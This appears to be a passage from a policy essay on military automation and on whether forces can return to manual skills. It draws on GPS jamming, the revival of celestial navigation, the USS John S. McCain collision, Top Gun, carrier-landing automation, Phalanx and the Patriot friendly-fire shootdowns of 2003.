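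Within 24 hours of the first US and Israeli strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, navigation systems on civilian ships in the region were showing them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, Hunt reports in *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon*. By March 7, jamming had affected about 1,000 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. Experts partly blame the ships' outdated receivers, which are probably worse than those in a mobile phone, according to Couronne and Malsang (2026) in *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?*

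Manual skill would have solved only part of this. The Strait of Hormuz is 21 miles across at its narrowest, so a fix from the stars is too coarse and too infrequent for steering through traffic. An experienced crew can look at the coast instead. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) accepts that this may be enough for one ship. But ships also broadcast their positions automatically to avoid collisions, and a ship with a spoofed receiver broadcasts a false one. Even a perfect navigator then has a chart full of ships that are somewhere else. When everyone depends on the same system, one crew's good training cannot make up for everybody else's bad data. (Missiles and drones, more than jamming, were what emptied the strait of traffic, as Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) points out.)

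Jamming near the strait also disrupted US aircraft and shipping in June 2026, according to a Pentagon report quoted in International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing* (2026). In April, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had credited the Space Force with superiority in space. Both statements can be true, because a jammer on the ground can block GPS signals locally while every satellite keeps working.

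Autonomous systems deepen the dependence on GPS. A person flying a drone by remote control can steer by what the camera shows, even if the drone's position is unknown. An autonomous drone needs its position to follow its route and find its target. The Belfer Center paper argues that as machines need less contact with their operators, they need more precise navigation. If an enemy jams both the control link and the satellite signal, a trained navigator at headquarters cannot help the drone.

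### Maps and compasses

Soldiers on foot have a simpler fallback than sailors. A map and compass work without a clear sky or an exact clock, the landmarks are usually close by, and the method only has to be accurate enough to get a patrol to the right hill. David Raymond, who served in Iraq with the Army in 2005, remembered that his base pinned paper maps to the walls next to the digital ones because the power kept failing. The frequent outages kept the paper maps in use without scheduled exercises.

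GPS hardly ever fails in peacetime training, so soldiers can go for years without needing a map. Commanders often warn about this, but the military is still studying how the dependence affects people. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a $200,000 project at the University of Texas at Arlington, funded by the Department of Defense. Over a year, the psychologists Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember when they navigate with and without aids.

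A soldier who follows an arrow on a screen may reach the right place without noticing the bridge, the ditch or the parked truck on the way. He would need these landmarks to find his way back if the screen failed, and his commander might also want to know about them. Weisberg and Ball hope to find out which features of a display make this problem worse, and whether some people depend on navigation aids more than others. If the design matters, the Army might protect soldiers' ability to find their way by changing the device, just as a tutoring program can give students hints instead of answers.

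The Army has also sought to substitute new equipment for old. *Suppressed GPS in Ukraine fuels development of US Army navigation tech* (Demarest, 2023) describes how the Army used the jamming in Ukraine as a benchmark for its new navigation devices. An official explained that the Army could reproduce what a potential enemy was doing and see how well its equipment performed.

### Other machines as the answer

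Machines that navigate without GPS are older than GPS's dominance. The Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s compared the height of the ground below it with a stored map, and later matched pictures of the scene below with stored images. Current systems use much the same ideas with better sensors. Each method fails under different conditions:

| Method | How it finds a position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
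| Inertial | Adds up the vehicle's own movements from a known start | Error grows until something corrects it |
| Visual | Matches camera images to stored pictures | Cloud, changing light and changing seasons |
| Terrain | Matches ground height to a stored map | Flat or featureless land |
| Magnetic | Matches the local magnetic field to a map | No detailed public map of the whole Earth |
| Star tracker | Measures the stars automatically | Needs a view of the sky |
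| Quantum inertial sensor | Senses movement with very little drift | Still five to ten years from regular use on small vehicles |

Star trackers automate celestial navigation. Spacecraft already use them, long-range missiles have used them to correct their course, and smaller versions that work in daylight are appearing. Cloud hampers them, as it did the Essex's crew.

Since no single navigation method works everywhere, Catherine Mignone proposes in the Belfer Center paper that drones carry several and switch to the next when one fails. Mignone built a simulation to illustrate the idea. In one run, a drone flew a 25-kilometer route over an atoll in the South China Sea under complete cloud cover. Terrain matching provided a position fix at 31 of the 44 checkpoints, magnetic readings provided one at 10, and cameras provided none. At the other three, the drone had to rely on its inertial sensors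 alone. Overall, it had a fix at 41 checkpoints, or 93 percent, with a median error of 21 meters.

This was a computer model, not a flight test, and its accuracy figures are targets. It also did not simulate an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. But even magnetic matching, the least accurate of the model's three map-matching methods, had a typical error of about 95 meters, compared with Rogers's 1.5 miles, or roughly 2,400 meters. If the real equipment is anywhere near as accurate as the model, it will be far more accurate than the sextant. It will also work continuously, including at night, without taking two officers away from other work for 18 hours a day.

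Cazalet (2026), in *Navigation via space junk, magnetic fields, and gravity*, reports that Honeywell is also working on ways to navigate by Earth's magnetic field, gravity and objects in orbit, including debris. Some proposed replacements would share GPS's weaknesses. For example, companies plan to broadcast navigation signals from satellites in lower orbits, but a war that destroyed GPS satellites could destroy those too.

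When GPS is denied, weapons and drones rely on other machines to navigate because people cannot do the task. For ships on the open ocean, the Navy has revived celestial navigation and added some software to it. Britain's government now similarly tells the civilian maritime sector to plan for disrupted satellite navigation and practice the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

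The machine alternatives are not yet in use as widely as their advocates want. The Belfer Center paper finds that major US programs for autonomous drones, aircraft and undersea vehicles do not require backup navigation of this kind in their designs, and that each program makes its own assumptions. The United States has worked on substitutes for GPS for decades and could still enter a war without enough of them. The Navy already has sextants, though they are a cruder backup.

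Better backup machines would also make manual practice harder to defend. A captain whose ship had an inertial system, a star tracker and a magnetic sensor could reasonably ask why the navigator should spend an hour a day with a sextant, and the Navy could face the decision of 1998 again. A navigator would rarely be more accurate than those machines, but if two of them disagreed by ten miles, a navigator who could take a sight would have a good chance of identifying the faulty one.

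## Ship handling, air combat and carrier landing

The Navy brought back celestial navigation without waiting for a disaster, but other reversals have followed very public failures. A force seems likely to return to an older way of working after a visible failure, if it still has people who know the old way. Two more US Navy cases, in ship handling and air combat, allow a rough test of that idea. In a third case, carrier landing, the Navy is now giving up a manual skill.

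### The collision of the John S. McCain

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was having trouble controlling both steering and speed. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain ordered that the helmsman keep the steering and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, take the throttles.

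During a handover on the bridge's touch screens, the crew mistakenly sent the steering to the lee helmsman's console and unlinked the two throttles, which had been moving together. The helmsman's controls no longer worked, so the crew believed the ship had lost its steering. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, concludes in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that steering was available at all times. Meanwhile, the two propellers were pushing unequally, and sailors at the backup steering position in the stern briefly turned the rudder to port. The destroyer swung into the tanker's path, and the ships collided within three minutes of the start of the turn, according to the Singapore Ministry of Transport.

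The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48. The NTSB puts the damage to the destroyer at over $100 million, while the Naval Safety Command puts the damage at over $223 million.

The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely (findings reprinted in PassageMaker). The crew was also steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against one console accidentally taking control from another. But the board's statement of probable cause begins with the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures (quoted in full in The Maritime Executive, *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*). The crew did not follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. A crew that knew its equipment better might have checked the second console first.

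New officers had little preparation for this kind of work. They received only a two-month introductory course before learning the rest at sea, according to a critical essay published at the time on the U.S. Naval Institute blog. Two months before the McCain accident, the destroyer Fitzgerald had hit a merchant ship, the Crystal. The Navy blamed the Fitzgerald's crew for ignoring basic practice in keeping track of other vessels, according to its findings in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017).

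In early 2018 the Navy checked the competence of 164 junior officers who had already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. The examiners had no concerns about only 27 of them (about one in six), some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. These officers were in their first years at sea, so most had probably never learned ship handling properly, and a refresher course would have been the wrong remedy.

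The Navy has since changed the controls and the training. In a survey, sailors overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles to touch screens. With levers, a sailor can feel that one is ahead of the other without having to read a screen. Task & Purpose reported that the Navy would start fitting levers to destroyers with the digital bridge system in the summer of 2020, three years after the collision, beginning with the Ramage. It is unclear how many destroyers have them now. The Navy also updated its introductory course and added another for junior officers of the deck. U.S. Naval Institute's *The Need for Basic Ship-Handling Instruction* (2021) calls these training changes great strides but argues that new officers still needed more practice in the basics.

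Of the three cases, the return to levers comes closest to a rollback, because the Navy decided to replace a newer device with the older kind. The change was also easy, because sailors using the touch screen had still steered the ship themselves and so had not lost the ability to push a lever. The Navy needed money and time in port more than it needed teachers. Making sailors better ship handlers was harder, and new levers could not do that.

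### The missile and the dogfight

In the 1960s the Navy's main fighter was the F-4 Phantom, which carried guided missiles and no gun. Its Sparrow missile homed on radar reflections and could, in principle, destroy an enemy aircraft before it came close. The Aviation Geek Club's *A Memorable Day* explains that F-4 crews got too little practice in close-in maneuvering because the Sparrow was supposed to end the fight first. Under the rules of engagement in Vietnam, crews could seldom fire it before the maneuvering began. In 1960 the Navy had also closed its Fleet Air Gunnery Unit, the main place where fighter pilots had shared what they knew.

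From June 1965 to September 1968, Navy and Air Force pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles and scored about one kill for every ten attempts. American fighters shot down two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten in Korea, according to War on the Rocks.

The Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why. His findings, known as the Ault report, were published as Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). His team identified more than 200 problems, ranging from factory inspections to shipping containers, rather than the few large defects it had hoped to find. The missiles had been built to hit large bombers flying high and straight, and the Sparrow took about five seconds to launch after a pilot committed to it. Pilots also had to look down at their displays while the enemy aircraft was turning.

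For the Sparrow, Ault's team estimated how often each step of an attack worked:

| Step | New missiles in tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile controls and missile guidance both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew does its part correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All steps succeed | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

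The bottom row is the product of the others (in combat, 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 = 0.13). Crews did much worse in combat than at home, but they were not the main reason the missile failed. Perfect crews alone would have raised the success rate from 13 to 19 percent, while perfect equipment with the same crews would have raised it to 68 percent.

The crews' main difficulty was knowing when to shoot. A missile could hit only from certain distances and angles, and the aircraft's computer calculated these poorly against a low, turning target, so pilots judged by eye. The Navy had increased its dogfight training once the war began, but Ault's team thought much of it was wasted because it didn't teach this judgment. When experienced fighter pilots from a test squadron flew practice fights on an instrumented range, they took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile would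 have missed. Even pilots who remembered how to dogfight therefore needed to combine their maneuvering skill with a new one that the gunnery unit had never taught in this form.

### How the Navy rebuilt the skill

The report recommended an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, in California, where commanders had already drawn up plans for it. The school became the Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Top Gun. According to Australian Aviation, it began as a department of VF-121, the squadron that trained F-4 crews for the Pacific Fleet. The first class started in March 1969, about two months after the report's date. Three of the course's four weeks covered air-to-air combat.

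The school could start so quickly because the knowledge was still available. The gunnery unit had been closed for only nine years, and a pilot who trained there at 25 in 1959 was 35 when the first class met. The Navy also still flew the F-8 Crusader, an older fighter with guns, whose pilots had kept up more of their close-combat practice. VF-121 had its own aircraft and instructors. Graduates could return to their squadrons and teach others, so a small school could reach much of the fleet.

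The Navy's delay in setting it up is harder to explain. The poor results were visible from early in the war, and both services had studied them several times. Ault's team noted that successive reports kept making the same recommendations while the kill rate stayed low. Visible failure alone was evidently not enough to bring change. Most of the earlier studies had looked at one part of the problem, such as testing or a single ship's performance, and nobody was responsible for fixing the whole problem. Ault's team asked for a senior officer to see its recommendations through.

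The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968, and heavy air fighting did not resume until 1972. This pause gave the Navy's school three years to train crews who would otherwise have been in combat.

### How much did Top Gun change?

Histories of Top Gun usually say the Navy's kill ratio rose from roughly two to one to about twelve to one after the fighting resumed. The Air Force did not overhaul its training in the same way until later, and its ratio stayed near the old level. Supporters of the school treat this as close to a natural experiment, since both services flew the F-4 against the same enemy.

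The experiment was confounded because the two services operated over different parts of North Vietnam and often met different types of MiG, and because the Navy was improving its missiles at the same time as its pilots' skills. Ault's team reported that a Sparrow modified for dogfights was already in service, with conversions of older missiles due to begin in April 1969. It also recommended a better seeker mode for the heat-seeking Sidewinder, clearer range displays and more careful maintenance. According to the figures in the table, reliable equipment could have raised the Sparrow's success rate much more than better crews could.

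Kill ratios based on few losses are also unstable. A side that shoots down 24 aircraft and loses 2 has a ratio of twelve to one, but two more losses would cut it to six to one.

Even so, the table understates what training could do. It covers only what happens once a crew tries to fire, so it omits how the crew got behind the enemy and whether it avoided being shot down. Better maneuvering improves both, and a lower loss rate raises the kill ratio even if the missiles are no better. Training probably explains a good part of the change, though the ratio alone can't show how much. For reversing automation, the size of the effect matters less than the Navy's recovery of a neglected skill within a few years, without giving up its missiles.

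### Landing with less work for the pilot

A jet landing on a carrier has to come down at a precise slope, line up with the deck and hold the right angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. That angle also sets the height of the tailhook, which must catch a wire on the deck. If the nose is too high, the hook catches early and slams the aircraft down, and if the nose is too low, the hook can miss the wires.

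These requirements used to interfere with one another. A pilot who was too high reduced power, which also disturbed the angle of attack, and then had to add power again before the descent became too steep. Jet engines take time to respond, so a late correction near the ship's stern was dangerous, as a carrier air wing commander explains in *New Carrier Landing Tech Wows Pilots on First Deployment* (2017).

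In 2016, the Navy introduced Precision Landing Mode, software then called MAGIC CARPET, on its F/A-18 fighters. Air Force Times' *Carrier landings no longer required for Navy pilots wings of gold* (2025) explains that when pilots adjust one of the three tasks in a carrier approach, they no longer have to adjust the others as much. The pilot uses the stick to choose a path, and the flight computer moves the flaps to change lift while the nose stays steady. The pilot still flies the approach, but makes fewer than 10 control adjustments in the last moments, down from about 300, according to SlashGear's *Do US Navy Pilots Use Autopilot To Land Jets On Aircraft Carriers?*

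The first version of the mode did not work if certain systems had failed. An upgrade that reached the fleet in late 2020 works despite such failures, even with one engine out, according to NAVAIR's *Navy's latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021). *Super Hornet FRS Squadron Marks a First* (Stratchko, 2021) reports that in February 2021 a training squadron aboard the carrier Gerald R. Ford qualified the first new pilots to use the mode. New F/A-18 pilots now train with it from their first day, and NAVAIR says it has reduced training requirements by up to half. *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings* (Panella, Roberts and Utterberg, 2021) states that the upgraded system has enough redundancy that pilots no longer need to train in the manual modes at all.

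### What student pilots no longer do

Student pilots first practice on the T-45 Goshawk, a training jet without Precision Landing Mode. They used to have to land it on a carrier before earning their wings. The last class of future fighter pilots required to do so qualified in March 2025, according to TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots*. Later students must still practice carrier-style landings on a runway ashore, but most will first land at sea later, in the fighter they will fly in the fleet.

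A few student pilots still qualify on a carrier during training. Twenty-six students qualified aboard the Dwight D. Eisenhower in June 2026, but only two were headed for fighters, according to *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training* (Trevithick, 2026). Of the rest, 17 were going to fly the E-2 Hawkeye, a propeller-driven radar aircraft, and seven were from foreign militaries. Both groups still have to qualify on a carrier.

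The Navy's next training jet will take the change further. The Navy requires it only to fly practice approaches that end before the wheels touch down, with simulators helping to teach the rest. One competitor, Sierra Nevada Corporation, had designed a jet that could also practice the touchdown. *SNC Withdraws From UJTS Competition, Leaving Textron As Sole Bidder* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the company withdrew in November 2026, objecting to the contract structure, and that its withdrawal left a single bid, based on a land-based trainer.

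The Navy gives two main reasons for dropping the carrier qualification requirement: better technology in its fighters and the need to get pilots to the fleet faster. It is short of pilots, and its carriers are busy. Lieutenant Commander Trevor Phillips-Levine, a naval aviator, told Sandboxx in *The Navy's plan for its next trainer jet* that putting a carrier to sea for qualification costs over $1 million a day. A trainer that never lands on a carrier can also have lighter landing gear, which makes it cheaper to buy and maintain, according to Task & Purpose.

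Before making the change, the Navy ran a trial between 2022 and 2024 comparing students who had qualified on a carrier in training with students who had not. Phillips-Levine says the second group did worse at the procedures for operating around the ship but not at the landing itself. This suggests that the old requirement taught something useful, which the Navy hopes to cover with better briefings. New fighter pilots trained with Precision Landing Mode during this period, so the trial provides little evidence of how either group would land without it.

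Older records also give the Navy some support. Panella and colleagues assembled nearly a million graded landings from 1997 to 2017, before the new mode could have had much influence. Among 134 pilots with enough data, grades from shore practice in the T-45 had a correlation of only 0.11 with grades in their first carrier landings in the F/A-18, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation (0.11² ≈ 0.012). But all of these pilots had done the practice, so it may still have brought them all up to a safe standard, even though the better students did not stay ahead. T-45 students did improve steadily over their first hundred practice landings.

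### The critics' worry

One of critics' two complaints is about exposure to the ship. An experienced fighter pilot told TWZ in 2020 that qualification also involves the radio calls, the traffic pattern and the stress, and finding out how a person copes with them. The Navy's trial partly supports this, since the untrained students fell behind on those procedures.

The other complaint is that pilots will lose the ability to land by hand. Executives at Sierra Nevada, who were trying to sell a trainer that would teach muscle memory, argued that it saves lives on a bad night. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode* responds to the worry that the skill could disappear entirely by arguing that a fault serious enough to disable the upgraded mode would also prevent a manual landing. If that is right, practicing manual landings to prepare for such a fault would be pointless.

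The reply works for broken hardware, but less well if the Navy came to distrust the software because of a flaw in its logic or a cyberattack. Redundant computers running the same program can share the same mistake. With the engines and flaps still working, a pilot could land the jet by hand, and the only obstacle would be lack of practice. Such a flaw may be very unlikely after years of good results, but it is the situation in which the Navy would want to revoke the mode.

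Panella and colleagues found that carrier-landing skill reached its lowest point as soon as 40 days after a pilot's last landing at sea. These pilots were landing manually, so the result suggests how fast an expert's skill declines, but not how long retraining takes.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Ship handling | Air combat | Carrier landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A collision that killed 10 sailors | Three years of poor results in combat | None so far |
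| Surviving expertise | Experienced mariners and sailors used to levers | Pilots from before 1960 and F-8 crews | Pilots who qualified before the change, and E-2 crews |
| Equipment | New levers, fitted ship by ship | The same fighters, improved missiles, more practice ranges | T-45s until about 2040, then a trainer that may not touch down |
| Time taken | Three years to the planned start of the refit | About eight months from Ault's orders to the first class | No return under way |
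| Depth of the return | Throttles and training changed, digital bridge kept | Dogfighting restored alongside missiles | None |

Surviving expertise looks close to essential. Both reversals had plenty of it, as did the return to celestial navigation, and Top Gun could hardly have opened in March 1969 without people who already knew what to teach. Visible failures mattered less consistently. One prompted the Navy to act on the throttles, but several years of bad results over Vietnam did not by themselves produce a school, and celestial navigation came back without any comparable disaster. Three or four cases from one navy can't settle the matter, especially since cases where nobody recovered the skill are less likely to become well known.

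The more important pattern for revocation may be that the Navy returned only partly to older methods. It took the touch-screen throttles out of service but kept its missiles, GPS and the rest of the digital bridge. For the most part, it trained people to work better with machines it still wanted. These successes are therefore less useful than they first seem to commanders who need to remove a machine altogether.

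A failure serious enough to prompt a return to manual carrier landing would at least be hard to miss. The crew would see a jet land badly, whereas a targeting program that picks the wrong building may go unnoticed for weeks. The Navy also has many people who could teach manual landing. Every fighter pilot who earned wings under the old requirement has landed a T-45 on a carrier by hand, and a student who did so at 24 in early 2025 will be 39 in 2040.

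By then, though, the Navy plans to have retired the T-45. E-2 crews may not preserve the skill either. Panella and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the E-2 would never have Precision Landing Mode, but Trevithick reports that the Navy is now moving to give the aircraft its own landing aid. If the Navy changed its mind in 2030, it could put students back on the carrier in jets it already owns, but in 2045 it might first have to buy a different trainer, and the instructors who remembered landing by hand would be close to retirement.

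## Tasks too fast or too large for people to take back

The Navy could go back to sextants, throttle levers and dogfighting because people had relied on all three before. Some military tasks may have no manual method to go back to. An incoming missile can leave too little time for a person to act, and a long target list can require more people than the force still employs. The lack of time comes from the limits of human ability, while staff shortages usually result from earlier decisions about budgets and posts.

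### Seconds to stop a missile

In late January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile (1,600 meters) of the US destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 kilometers per hour, or 306 meters per second, so the missile was about five seconds from the ship (1,600 ÷ 306 ≈ 5.2).

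Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that U.S. Navy ships have carried since 1980. The Navy's *MK 15* (2021) says the gun finds, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. It fires 75 rounds a second, so its 1,550 rounds last about 21 seconds. A human gunner would have to do all of this in about five seconds and would get only one attempt. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as made for responses that "exceed human reaction times."

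The Phalanx gun is a destroyer's last line of defense. Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar to its longer-range missiles, provides the outer layers. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defense official would not explain why the Gravely had resorted to Phalanx.

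The time a crew has for a longer-range shot depends on when the radar first detects the incoming missile. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles until they are close, so a radar 20 meters above the water can detect a missile 5 meters above it from only about 28 kilometers away. The table below assumes detection at that distance, interception at eight miles (12.9 kilometers) and a defending missile that averages 1,000 meters per second. That speed and the two heights are illustrative.

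| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| First detection to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Time still left at the eight-mile mark | 42 s | 14 s |
| Flight time of the defending missile | 13 s | 13 s |
| Left to identify the threat and decide | 37 s | 4 s |

The last row is the first row minus the two between them. An experienced officer might well identify and approve one slow target in 37 seconds, but three missiles arriving together would leave only about 12 seconds for each. In four seconds, the officer could press a button but hardly check anything first. An enemy can therefore take away the manual option by choosing a faster missile, even if the crew's skills haven't changed.

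*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how gun crews once defended against air attack by hand, finding aircraft by sight and sound and putting up a "curtain of steel". Bombers that could carry nuclear weapons made it vital to hit targets much farther away, and the missiles that could do this were too expensive to fire in large numbers. The researchers concluded that threats had become too fast and air defense too complex to manage without automated support. Even if an army had kept its old gunners in practice, it could not use them against a ballistic missile.

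### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic mode. Patriot's apparent success,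 which outside scientists soon disputed, made the Army overconfident, and it then cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the system's developers or trainers.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But US Patriot units also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

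The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power without warning the crew. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its criteria covered such missiles worldwide instead of only the few Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture. They followed their self-defense rules and fired.

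Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute, and FlightGlobal reports slightly less, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The shorter figure may cover only the time left after the computer had classified the jet. With a minute, the crew could have radioed the neighboring battery, which had a link to headquarters. The inquiry found that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. But waiting could have killed them if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile.

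Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or did not know, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on a Navy F/A-18.

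Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft, which makes the system seem worse at telling friend from foe than it was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, although many of those flights never came near a battery. Because there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, a tiny error rate was enough to make two of the 11 targets friendly aircraft. A person could have used information the computer lacked, such as which aircraft were due to land nearby.

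### Why the operators trusted the system

The Army asked Hawley's team to find out why Patriot operators had not intervened. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses never taught this. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. They practiced fixed routines, which made them look ready for combat. The Army also often gave important posts to inexperienced people. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to give to crews with so little training.

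The operators were also watching for an event that hardly ever happened. The general who commissioned the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley came to believe that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. The operators had the authority to stop both shots, but most had probably never learned the judgment to use it, so this was more a failure to acquire a skill than a loss of one. Hawley's specialty is human performance, which might incline him to blame training, but the Defense Science Board also criticized training that taught operators to trust the software.

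A 2003 Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later added more checks before each shot and trained operators on incidents like those of 2003, including how to question the computer's classification of a target. It also tried a larger command post because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone.

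In 2006, soldiers preparing to test new software and the larger command post finished their training without reaching the required standard. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. By 2017, courses were not much longer, and the Army was still moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

The Army kept Patriot anyway. Hawley never wanted the Army to give up automation, because an enemy that fired many ballistic missiles at once would overwhelm people who tried to control each interception. He wanted better-prepared crews who knew when to doubt the machine. *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that the Army plans four more Patriot battalions and calls the Patriot force its "most stressed" element.

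### Partial revocation

A military can keep an automated system but withdraw its permission to act against some targets, or in some places or at some times. Commanders and advisers tried or proposed several such partial revocations for Patriot.

| Limit | Permission withdrawn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Firing without an operator's approval | Too slow for ballistic missiles |
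| Launchers on standby | Firing before someone readies a launcher | Dangerous if crews forget that the system is still in automatic mode |
| Air Force approval of every shot | Firing on the Army's own authority | Often too slow for ballistic missiles |
| Safe corridors for returning aircraft | Firing at aircraft in those corridors | Helps only pilots who can stay inside them |

The Air Force, having lost confidence in Patriot's targeting decisions, imposed the strictest of these limits after the second shootdown. It barred batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. In Hawley's view, this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017, so the limit lasted long enough to count as a revocation rather than a long override.

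The revocation threshold, (Va − Vm) + C, helps explain why a partial revocation can make sense when a full one does not. In this example, Va is the value of letting Patriot fire automatically, and Vm is the value of having people approve each shot.

| Target | Va | Vm | C | Threshold | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 100 | 5 | 3 | 98 | 15 |
| Aircraft | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
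| Both together | 120 | 23 | 5 | 102 | 40 |

A commander who had to choose a single rule would keep automatic fire, because 40 is well below 102. If he could set separate rules, he would withdraw it for aircraft and keep it for ballistic missiles. That would remove 25 of the 40 units of harm for a loss of only 4. Some harm would remain because the system shot down the F/A-18 while responding to a false ballistic missile.

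The aircraft row has such a low threshold partly because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, beyond defending itself against anti-radiation missiles. Slower approval could do much more harm against an enemy with a strong air force. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time, so it recommended both more operator control and a fix for the identification equipment.

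A force can take back part of a system's work only if the design allows it. Hawley's main complaint was that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. The standby order was meant to add such a point from outside the system, but it failed because the software did not treat "ready" as the officer meant it. Separate switches for each kind of target might have made the same policy safe.

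Lawmakers could impose similar limits. A 2026 paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that have too little time to wait would be exempt. The exemption is sensible, because a five-second wait would have used up all the time the Gravely's gun had. But even where five seconds are available, they may not be enough for real judgment, since the operators who shot down the Tornado may have had a minute.

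### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Targeting on land is less rushed than missile defense, so the main limit on manual work is the number of people available. Maven cut the staff needed from more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell to roughly 20 in the exercises that Probasco studied.

The comparison leaves out many of the people who made the smaller cell possible, and counting them would show a smaller reduction in staff. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the system, working alongside the soldiers in 90-day cycles. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. However, these engineers could not take over the work if the Army withdrew the software, because they don't know how to find targets without it.

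Restoring the 2003 method would take an organization as well as skilled people. If the Army found 100 former analysts willing to teach, and each could train ten people in three months, they could train 2,000 people in half a year. But the Army would need 2,000 people to send them, and posts, equipment and pay for those people afterwards. It would also need experienced officers to run the shifts and settle disputes between sections. Armies mostly promote such officers from within, so an army that cuts its lieutenants' posts now may be short of majors about ten years later, and it can't simply hire replacements.

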